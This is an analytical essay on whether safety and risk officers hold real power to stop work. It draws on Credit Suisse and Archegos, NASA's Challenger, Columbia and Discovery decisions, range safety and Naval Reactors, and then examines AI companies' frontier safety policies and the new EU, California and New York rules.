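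In early 2021 Credit Risk Management lowered Archegos's credit rating but raised both of its limits, one of them with the investment bank CRO's approval. In February it proposed asking for another $1 billion in margin. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and settled for $500 million, most of it money that Archegos already had on deposit there. Software engineers had meanwhile calculated that Archegos would have to post another $3 billion in margin if its swaps followed the stricter rules for its ordinary share trading. The investigators found no evidence that the head of Prime Services Risk passed this figure on. Credit Risk Management could not easily have calculated the figure itself, because its system did not show a client's individual positions and it had to ask Prime Services Risk for them.

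By then, payments to Archegos needed approval from both the business and the risk function, which gave the independent risk officers something close to a veto. Between 11 and 19 March they approved $2.4 billion in payments. Archegos was entitled to the money under its contract, so the bank would have had to demand more margin before it could refuse, and everyone had been avoiding that confrontation. The group's CRO, the most senior risk officer in the bank, recalled first hearing of Archegos on 24 March, two days before it defaulted.

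Credit Risk Management was independent and free to object, but its senior staff did not press the objections their juniors raised. The senior staff were also short of experience. Of the 94 managing directors in the risk function in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, most of them involuntarily, and the bank filled most of the vacancies by promoting from within.

Archegos probably deceived the bank about its positions elsewhere. In 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison. But Archegos had been over the bank's own risk limits for almost a year before it defaulted. Credit Suisse says it dismissed business and risk staff, fined several of them, and introduced compulsory minimum margins and strict deadlines for correcting breaches. The group's CRO, Lara Warner, left in April 2021. UBS took over Credit Suisse two years later, after customers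 withdrew their money.

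## Has any organization given safety staff a veto that holds?

Credit Suisse's risk officers had something close to a veto over payments to Archegos and never used it. On the night of 27 January 1986, the engineers responsible for the space shuttle's booster rockets objected to launching Challenger, but their own managers overruled them before midnight. NASA launched the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

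Three American arrangements are meant to withstand that kind of pressure: the independent engineers and safety officers NASA appointed after a second disaster, the officers who can destroy a rocket in flight, and the Navy's nuclear reactor programme.

### The night before Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's boosters. If a seal failed, burning gas could escape and destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a seal had failed on an earlier flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, could waive the constraint himself even though it threatened his own schedule, and he did so six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials above him who approved launches knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

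The forecast for the launch on 28 January was about 26°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings and slow their sealing. The earlier flight with the coldest O-rings, at 53°F, had the worst leakage of soot past a seal. On a conference call the evening before the launch, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

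Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation not to launch. Its managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol recommended launching. The Presidential Commission concluded that the managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

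Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its rocket was ready. That night he felt he had to show that it wasn't, but "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The evidence was mixed. Soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not put a number on the danger. If doubtful launches had to wait, that uncertainty would have strengthened the case against launching.

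Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He had a point, since nobody can keep a schedule if limits appear overnight. But the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he relied on the written launch criteria and would not have launched if they had included a 53°F minimum. The same limit would probably have stopped the launch if it had been written down a month earlier. Instead, Mulloy's superior decided not to pass the dispute upwards, and Thomas never heard of it.

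Thiokol reassigned Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, after he told the commission that he had argued for a delay. The company reinstated him when members of Congress objected, and he led the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly left the company.

### Safety staff who depended on the programme

The commission wanted an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created an office at headquarters that July, but its head did not get that authority, and safety staff still relied on other programmes for funding. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing seven more astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch.

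The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres. The programme's budget determined how much safety work it could buy, and the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the managers they were supposed to check. One official at the Johnson Space Center advised the programme on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was assessing his own work.

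NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice. Safety staff could either approve the programme's analysis or try to win a committee argument against people who nearly always knew more. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had some formal authority but very little real authority.

During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, without the pictures that might have shown it. Waivers had also become routine. Of 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, 3,233 had waivers, and NASA had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

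In 2002, a task force suggested that an independent safety body hold one of three "keys" to each launch, alongside NASA and its main contractor. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this imperfect but agreed that someone independent should be able to halt launch preparations. Its main recommendation went further, giving an independent engineering authority charge of the technical requirements and every waiver to them. One board member, Stephen Turcotte, said in a news report by Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under such a rule, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint.

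NASA responded by appointing "technical authorities", senior engineers and safety officers who report up to the head of the agency through a chain that bypasses programme managers. Under NASA's (2023) launch safety rules for its Wallops Flight Facility in Virginia, if a safety authority won't agree to a change in a requirement, the programme must appeal to the next safety authority up, and so on until someone resolves the dispute.

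### Discovery flies over two objections

The new system faced a public test in June 2006, when NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery. Its fuel tank had 37 small foam ramps that kept ice from forming on metal brackets. The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed 0.121 pounds, compared with 1.67 pounds for the piece that doomed Columbia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Engineers believed a ramp could shed at most 0.2 pounds, but they could not prove it.

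At the end of a two-day review, the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted to delay the flight until NASA had redesigned the ramps. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres who also called the risk unacceptable. Spaceflight Now reported that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally in that category.

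The managers who wanted to fly had technical arguments too. They had already removed a larger ramp from the tank and wanted to test that change in flight before making another major one. According to Spaceflight Now, a redesigned ramp had also lost a large chunk in a wind tunnel, while the old design lost only a little. The administrator, Michael Griffin, rejected the engineers' "probable/catastrophic" rating of the danger (Harwood, 2006, *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision*) and decided to launch.

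O'Connor and Scolese signed the flight certificate but crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA might lose the vehicle. Both added that they did not intend to appeal. They thought the danger was to the shuttle and not to its crew, because if foam damaged the heat shield, the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. O'Connor also told reporters that he had voted no partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin. The decision had reached Griffin by then, and nobody at NASA outranked him.

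Some news reports that week said the two men opposed the launch, and others said they did not. Both were partly true, because the men had refused their consent but accepted Griffin's right to override them when he did so. The officials who approved the Challenger launch in 1986 had never heard of the engineers' objections. In 2006 the head of the agency heard the two men's objections in person and took responsibility for the risk, and the public could read the dissenters' notes. The joint statement quoted in *NASA’s Chief Engineer, Safety Officer Weigh in on STS-121 Launch Decision* calls the result an informed decision.

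Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. The safe landing does not show who was right, since even a flight with a one in twenty chance of disaster would usually return safely. Neither dissenter suffered for his vote. O'Connor remained safety chief until 2011, and Scolese ran NASA as acting administrator for part of 2009.

Technical authority ensured that the objection reached the top, but not that it would prevail. The objection caused almost no delay, because Griffin did not wait for the redesign. The case does not show what would have happened if O'Connor had thought the crew was likely to die, which would have given him much more reason to appeal or resign.

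### The officer who can destroy a rocket

The range safety officer at Cape Canaveral used an effective veto on the day of the Challenger disaster. After the shuttle broke apart, its two boosters kept flying out of control, and he destroyed them by radio without needing permission from Mulloy or anyone else.

A range is a site for launching and tracking rockets. The US Space Force runs the two main American ones, in Florida and California, under rules issued by Space Systems Command (2022). The range's safety office draws "destruct lines" on a map before each launch, placed so that debris from a rocket destroyed at the line will not reach protected areas. During the flight, a computer keeps calculating where the rocket would land if its engines stopped. For government launches with a manual destruct system, an official called the mission flight control officer may destroy the rocket in several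 situations:

- Reliable tracking data show that the predicted landing point has crossed a destruct line.
- The rocket is flying so erratically that the officer judges it too dangerous to continue, even though it has not crossed a line.
- The officer can't tell how the rocket is performing, and it could still reach a protected area.

In the last situation, a lack of information is a reason to stop, whereas at Thiokol it had counted as a reason to go ahead. Even a rocket that is flying perfectly may be destroyed if no sensor has picked it up by the time it could endanger people.

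The flight control officer answers to the range commander, not the team launching the rocket. During the flight, the officer alone decides whether to destroy the rocket and doesn't need the launch team to carry out the order. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, explains how the destruct signal worked in the 1960s. Receivers on the rocket cut off the fuel to the engines, then set off small charges that split the tanks, so that the propellant burned up before the wreckage landed.

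In flight, this arrangement meets all three conditions for stopping work. The officer sees tracking data normally no more than a quarter of a second old, has written authority to act, and sends the signal before anyone could hear an appeal. The decision can mean losing an expensive rocket and its cargo, and occasionally the rocket might have recovered.

Before liftoff, the officer's position is weaker. The officer may halt the countdown if required range equipment, such as tracking, fails. The safety office must also suspend government operations that break the range's safety manual, so a stop looks less like a personal decision. But the range commander can waive mandatory safety requirements for government launches. Space Systems Command's *Guidance Memorandum to AFSPCI 13-610, Launch & Range Operations* (June 2026) confirms that the commander or a designee makes the launch decision for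 those flights and accepts the necessary risk. The commander also answers to the head of Space Systems Command, which buys many of the military's launches, so the separate chains of command meet at a person who wants both safety and launches.

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses a commercial flight, it is responsible for public safety and can halt the launch. The range commander's power to stop the launch depends on the range's agreement with the company.

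Automation has moved much of the safety staff's influence to the weeks before launch. Many rockets now carry a computer that compares the rocket's position with preloaded limits and destroys the rocket if it crosses one. For government launches, the safety office supplies the files containing those limits. A government representative monitors the system until liftoff and can ask for a hold. After liftoff, range staff watch a display that may run several seconds late, mainly to warn people and send help.

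Pleading has no effect on the onboard computer, but no one can use judgement to correct a bad limit in its files either. The hardware can also perform poorly. When SpaceX's first full Starship test went wrong over the Gulf coast in April 2023, the automatic system fired its charges, but the rocket took much longer than expected to break up.

### A director who is hard to remove

Naval Reactors, a joint organization of the Navy and the Department of Energy, designs and oversees the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. The fleet runs the ships from day to day, but only within limits that Naval Reactors sets. A captain can't exceed those limits by overruling a safety adviser on his own staff, because another organization sets them.

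Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme and led it until 1982, posted his own representatives at shipyards and contractors' plants. They reported directly to him rather than to the local commander or plant manager, so bad news did not have to pass through the person it might embarrass. At Los Alamos in 2011, by contrast, managers waited before telling their leading criticality engineer about the plutonium rods. A representative who lives near the shipyard for years may still grow friendly with its managers, which is a reason to rotate representatives.

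Long tenure protects the director's decisions. When Rickover left, President Reagan signed an order setting the director's term at eight years. The secretaries of energy and the navy could end it early only if both agreed. Most naval commands last two or three years, so a director will usually outlast an admiral who resents a refusal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the term as at least eight years and valued it mainly for preserving knowledge.

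Naval Reactors thus has good information, clear authority and strong protection on appeal. But its director isn't an independent safety officer, because the same organization develops the reactors and decides whether they are safe. The board admired this arrangement because it made safety the engineers' own job instead of leaving it to a separate office of inspectors. The arrangement works only if the director cares more about safety than about finishing reactors, and a long term would protect a reckless director as well as a careful one. The programme tries to guard against this by insisting on minority opinions. If nobody offers one, managers are supposed to look for weaknesses themselves.

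The delay it causes is hard to measure, because no one can know how much sooner a bolder design would have gone to sea. A related Navy programme gives some idea. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy restricted how deep its submarines could go and how they could manoeuvre until each had passed a new safety certification. The boats stayed in service, but at reduced performance. Research managers may find limits like these easier to accept than a complete stop.

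By 2003 the nuclear fleet had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That is an excellent record, but the true rate could still be as high as about one accident per 1,800 reactor-years (with no accidents, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly three divided by the number of reactor-years). The record also doesn't show how much of the safety came from the director's independence and how much from good training and conservative engineering.

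The board's other favourable comparison has a similar weakness. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit, independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. The launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9 percent, against 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Some of that difference may be because the Air Force bought more reliable rockets and paid for more testing.

### Do these vetoes work only for familiar hazards?

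A scientist could object that rockets and reactors do much the same thing each time, so engineers know what can go wrong. Research is supposed to be new, and the people best able to judge its dangers may disagree about whether there are any. On this view, safety staff can set in advance how far a rocket may stray before they destroy it, but they can't set a similar limit for experiments on an unfamiliar virus.

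The objection is strongest against copying Naval Reactors, whose staff have decades of experience with similar machines. A university biosafety officer will never know a new virus as well as they know a reactor. Even so, the Navy's nuclear safety programme began with its first nuclear-powered ship, when nobody had that experience, and its strict rules were in place before much of the knowledge was gained.

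NASA's history gives the objection less support. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized managers for treating the shuttle as operational when it was still developmental. Thiokol's engineers and NASA disagreed about whether cold affected the seals, and in 2006 experts disagreed about the ramps, much as researchers dispute hazards in their own work. These were also the cases in which managers reversed or overrode safety objections, so the scientist is right that vetoes are harder to sustain when experts disagree.

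Range safety suggests a way to avoid some of these disputes. The flight control officer doesn't have to understand why a rocket has veered off course, even if it is the first of its kind, but only where the debris would fall. The range and the launch team agree on limits for where debris may fall before anyone knows whether they will be needed. A laboratory could do the same for anything it can measure. It might agree that work with a new virus stops if the air pressure that keeps germs inside drops below a set level, or if the pressure gauge fails. The officer could then stop the work without having to convince the virologist that the virus was dangerous.

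Some research dangers can't be measured this way. A published method may help someone make a weapon, or an experiment may produce a more contagious strain than anyone predicted. By the time either problem showed up, it would be too late to stop, so the decision has to come before the work starts. That decision depends on who has to prove their case. If the scientist has to show that the experiment is safe enough, an officer can stop it by pointing to what nobody knows. That rule would also block some harmless and valuable experiments, and a star scientist will argue that his is one of them.

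## Who has the formal power to stop work at an AI company?

The companies that build the most capable AI models write their own rules about when dangerous work has to wait. A typical rule sets a threshold, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and lists the protections the company needs before it releases a model that crosses it. The best-known rules come from Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX.

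| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meta (February 2025) | xAI (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | In-house experts | Safety and research staff | In-house teams | Research and product teams | In-house staff |
| Who recommends | The same experts, in a draft report | Safety Advisory Group | Not specified | The teams and expert reviewers | Not specified |
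| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal councils | Senior managers | Not specified |
| Who can override | The board; in one situation the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve too | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Training and internal use | Both, but a delay is compulsory in only two scenarios | Training, at the highest risk level | Some large-scale internal use | Training, at the highest risk level | Unclear |
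| Separate say for the security chief | None | None | None | None | None |

These documents change often. Google revised its framework in April 2026, and OpenAI was preparing a new one that August.

### Anthropic requires two approvals

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in-house experts assess the dangers of the company's models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead. The officer also approves relevant decisions about individual models, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, and receives reports of breaches.

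On paper this is a veto, because the decision needs both approvals. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two. It also doesn't give the officer a fixed term or protection against dismissal, both of which the director of Naval Reactors has.

In October 2024 the job went to Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic and was its chief science officer, so the officer was himself a star scientist. A chief executive would have found it hard to tell Kaplan that he didn't understand the work, and losing him would have seriously hurt Anthropic. But he would have been stopping research that he helped to lead, at a company in which he held a founder's stake.

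The timetable weakens the check somewhat. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model. If it concludes that a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may be using the model in the meantime. In some cases an outside reviewer must also examine the report, but can only comment, and the comments may arrive after the decision.

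Employees can also check the decision. At least 200 must receive the full report, and nearly everyone else gets a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full version. Anthropic said it made the change because some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. The change is a reasonable security measure, but fewer people can now notice if something is missing from a report.

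### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. The company retained a version of that promise until February 2026. Under the policy's 2025 edition, if a model needed stronger protections than the company could provide immediately, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

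On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the unconditional promise with conditional ones. Under the current text, Anthropic must delay work for safety in two scenarios, both involving models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
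- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It must then match their protections before continuing.

In the most likely situation, which falls between the two, several companies are close together and some are careless. The policy doesn't require a pause in that case. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

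The company's main reason was that safety depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping model training while competitors raced ahead.

Whether that is right depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's work adds a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe and its competitors' work adds 2 percent. If Anthropic pauses and its competitors become more reckless, raising the risk from their work to 2.5 percent, the total still falls from about 3 percent to 2.5 percent. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the risk from competitors by more than the 1 percentage point it removes. Anthropic wrote that the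 situation it feared had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw a draft of the new policy. He told *Time* that he understood the change but worried that, without clear tripwires, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

Painter's worry matters for anyone inside the company who wants to stop something. Earlier editions listed specific protections for each level, so an officer could object that one was missing, much as a biosafety officer can check whether a committee approved a strain. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and instead asks what a developer can argue about the risk. An officer would have to persuade the chief executive that an argument was weak, which is harder than showing that a protection was missing.

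The old thresholds were already becoming difficult to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

The new policy adds one safeguard. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because its models add little to dangers that other companies are already creating. That is also the argument a chief executive would most naturally use to overrule an objection. But the people who write and approve the report largely determine whether the argument counts as a major part of the report.

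### A trust that appoints directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly against shareholders' profits. The trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, is meant to keep the directors to that purpose. It can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public.

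The trustees could therefore choose directors who would dismiss a chief executive for ignoring safety. That is a drastic way to settle a dispute over one training run, and the run might finish before they had replaced anyone. Since April 2026 they have also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes. These powers should help them learn about a problem, but the policy doesn't let them halt work directly, except in the case where it requires their approval.

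The planned share sale would also give the founders more power. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Employees who agreed with a worried safety officer could in principle vote to back the trustees, but a long pause might reduce the value of their shares.

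### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior people from across the company examines the evidence and recommends what protections a model needs. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision, and may accept whatever risk remains. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also describes the group as advisory. Because the group only makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership appoints its members, it has less formal authority than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

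The framework has two risk levels. OpenAI must not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must also have protections in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the first model at the "Critical" level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

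A Critical rating gives a safety adviser a strong argument, because the company's own rule requires protections before training continues. But the chief executive has the final say on whether those protections are sufficient. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing them and judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI had that exception in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change.

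OpenAI was already revising the framework when Astra received its rating. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new edition. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, links new precautions to the first signs of Astra's abilities and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20 percent.

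It is less clear who now does the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If an advisory group loses the staff who supply its evidence, it keeps its formal role but has much less to tell the chief executive.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has the strongest formal power to stop a release at any of the five companies. The attorneys general of Delaware and California did not block OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, in return for commitments about how the company would operate. One commitment was that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model met OpenAI's own standards for release. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the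 business, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not a voting member of the business's own board.

OpenAI made that commitment to two state attorneys general, so it can't drop it as easily as a company can rewrite a voluntary policy. But the committee's explicit power to halt covers only releases, and a model can be stolen or cause harm before it is released. The directors also work part-time and rely on OpenAI's staff to tell them about problems, so their real authority depends on how much they learn.

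### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind announced the third version of its framework in a post by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025). Before a release, the company reviews the safety case for any model that has reached a relevant danger level. The third version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Under an earlier version, from February 2025, plans for dangerous models went to internal councils for approval. Outsiders can't tell from the framework whether one council member could block a plan or who could overrule a council.

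Meta's February 2025 framework had the bluntest wording. If a model could uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome and Meta couldn't reduce the danger, the company would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. At the next level down, it would not release the model. Senior managers made these decisions after research and product teams and other reviewers had assessed the risk. In the most dangerous cases, the protections against theft had to be technically feasible and "commercially practicable", a phrase a manager could cite to reject a costly request from the security team.

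xAI's August 2025 framework assigned "risk owners" to deal with particular dangers. It listed temporarily shutting down a system as one possible response to an imminent threat but did not specify who could order the shutdown.

### Where the security chiefs sit

None of the five companies appears to have published who its security chief reports to. Anthropic's current policy doesn't mention the post, although much of the policy is about protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that nobody can steal the model by copying them.

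OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee, its most powerful safety body, in May 2024. The members included the company's head of security and its chief executive, Sam Altman. That September OpenAI restricted membership to outside directors, which made the committee more independent of Altman but also removed the head of security.

Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice-president for security and privacy, was the first of three authors on the announcement of its 2025 framework. That suggests he had some influence over the framework, but helping to write a policy doesn't give him a vote on each model.

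Security staff have more direct power over access. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans under which its security team would review changes to infrastructure, and nobody would keep permanent, high-level access to the weights. A researcher who needed access would have to give a reason and get another employee's approval. This would let security staff delay a star scientist's request without asking the chief executive to cancel a project. The company also planned an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes, and the council would presumably hear any complaint from the researcher.

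In May 2025 Anthropic changed the security standard for its most capable models at the time so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. The company reasoned that few employees could do this and that the dangers it was guarding against did not depend much on theft. A security officer who wanted to limit a leading researcher's access could no longer cite the standard as a reason.

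The 2026 policy recommends that companies treat insiders much more strictly once AI can automate research, with controls on what their most privileged technical employees can do, "up to and including the company's CEO". No other passage in the policy addresses a technical override by the chief executive. It is one of several recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone.

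### The European code comes closest to an independent officer

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm to the public. They can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

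The safety chapter requires companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four roles:

- The board or one of its committees oversees how the company handles the risk.
- Executives who run activities such as research own the risks those activities create.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work.
- An internal auditor or similar person checks that the system works.

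The monitoring executive cannot also run research or product development, much as banks separate traders from risk officers. This would rule out a chief science officer, so Anthropic would need someone other than Kaplan if he still led research. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

A company that has signed the code may continue developing, using or offering a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The code lets the company choose who determines this. It doesn't give the monitoring executive the right to refuse, so that person could object without effect, as Credit Suisse's risk officers did.

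The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, which would give the company some reason to heed a monitoring executive's warning.

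### California protects the people who warn

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it makes sure staff follow its procedures. Under the law, each company chooses who makes the decisions.

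The state can penalize a company for breaking its published framework, so a safety officer can warn that going ahead would be illegal as well as unwise. But companies may keep their most demanding promises in a different document. Anthropic handles California's requirements in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has its own section on who is responsible for managing risk. OpenAI (2026) says it applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Failing to follow those extra practices may not violate SB 53.

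The penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The fine alone would give a chief executive little reason to back an officer against a star researcher, although the publicity of a state lawsuit might worry him more.

SB 53's whistleblower rules may help officers more. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This covers safety staff and probably many security staff. An employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and regularly update their directors on those reports.

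If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden could have mattered in a dispute like Peiter Zatko's with Twitter, where the company said it fired him for poor performance. The protection covers reporting a danger, so an engineer who shut down a training run without permission could not rely on it in the same way.

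Anthropic's policy offers similar protection to staff who report breaches of it. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

### New York's law starts in January

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed that June would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required companies to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but would not have given them the power to stop anything. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced much of the text with rules close to California's.

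New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act creates an AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks' CISOs to approve certain exceptions to security rules in writing. The Act has no equivalent requirement for AI companies. It also has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law for protection.

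None of these laws gives a named officer inside an AI company the power to stop work. The state laws could also be weakened, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and slow development at the frontier. It would also place outside evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's. These evaluators could learn about a dangerous project early, as the Navy's resident representatives do at shipyards, but access alone wouldn't let them halt it.

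## Have safety or security staff at AI companies stopped anything?

AI companies halted training or held back releases several times in 2026, and Anthropic delayed one model partly to protect its weights better. The companies presented nearly all of these stops as decisions of the whole company and did not disclose who had asked for them. There appears to be no public case of a security team ordering researchers to stop and prevailing. When safety staff are known to have had doubts about a launch, the launch has usually gone ahead.

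### Employees overrule OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and they could remove him without asking investors. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them, which made the threat credible.

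Altman returned within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who had removed him, left the board. A third, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had signed the employees' letter and also lost his seat.

People still disagree about whether the dispute concerned safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. WilmerHale, a law firm hired to investigate after Altman's return, concluded that the directors had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It found that they had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

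Employees also had money at stake. A planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without Altman. The directors had the formal authority to remove him but could not run the company without its staff. A safety officer who refused to approve a popular launch would face the same employees with far less authority than the directors had.

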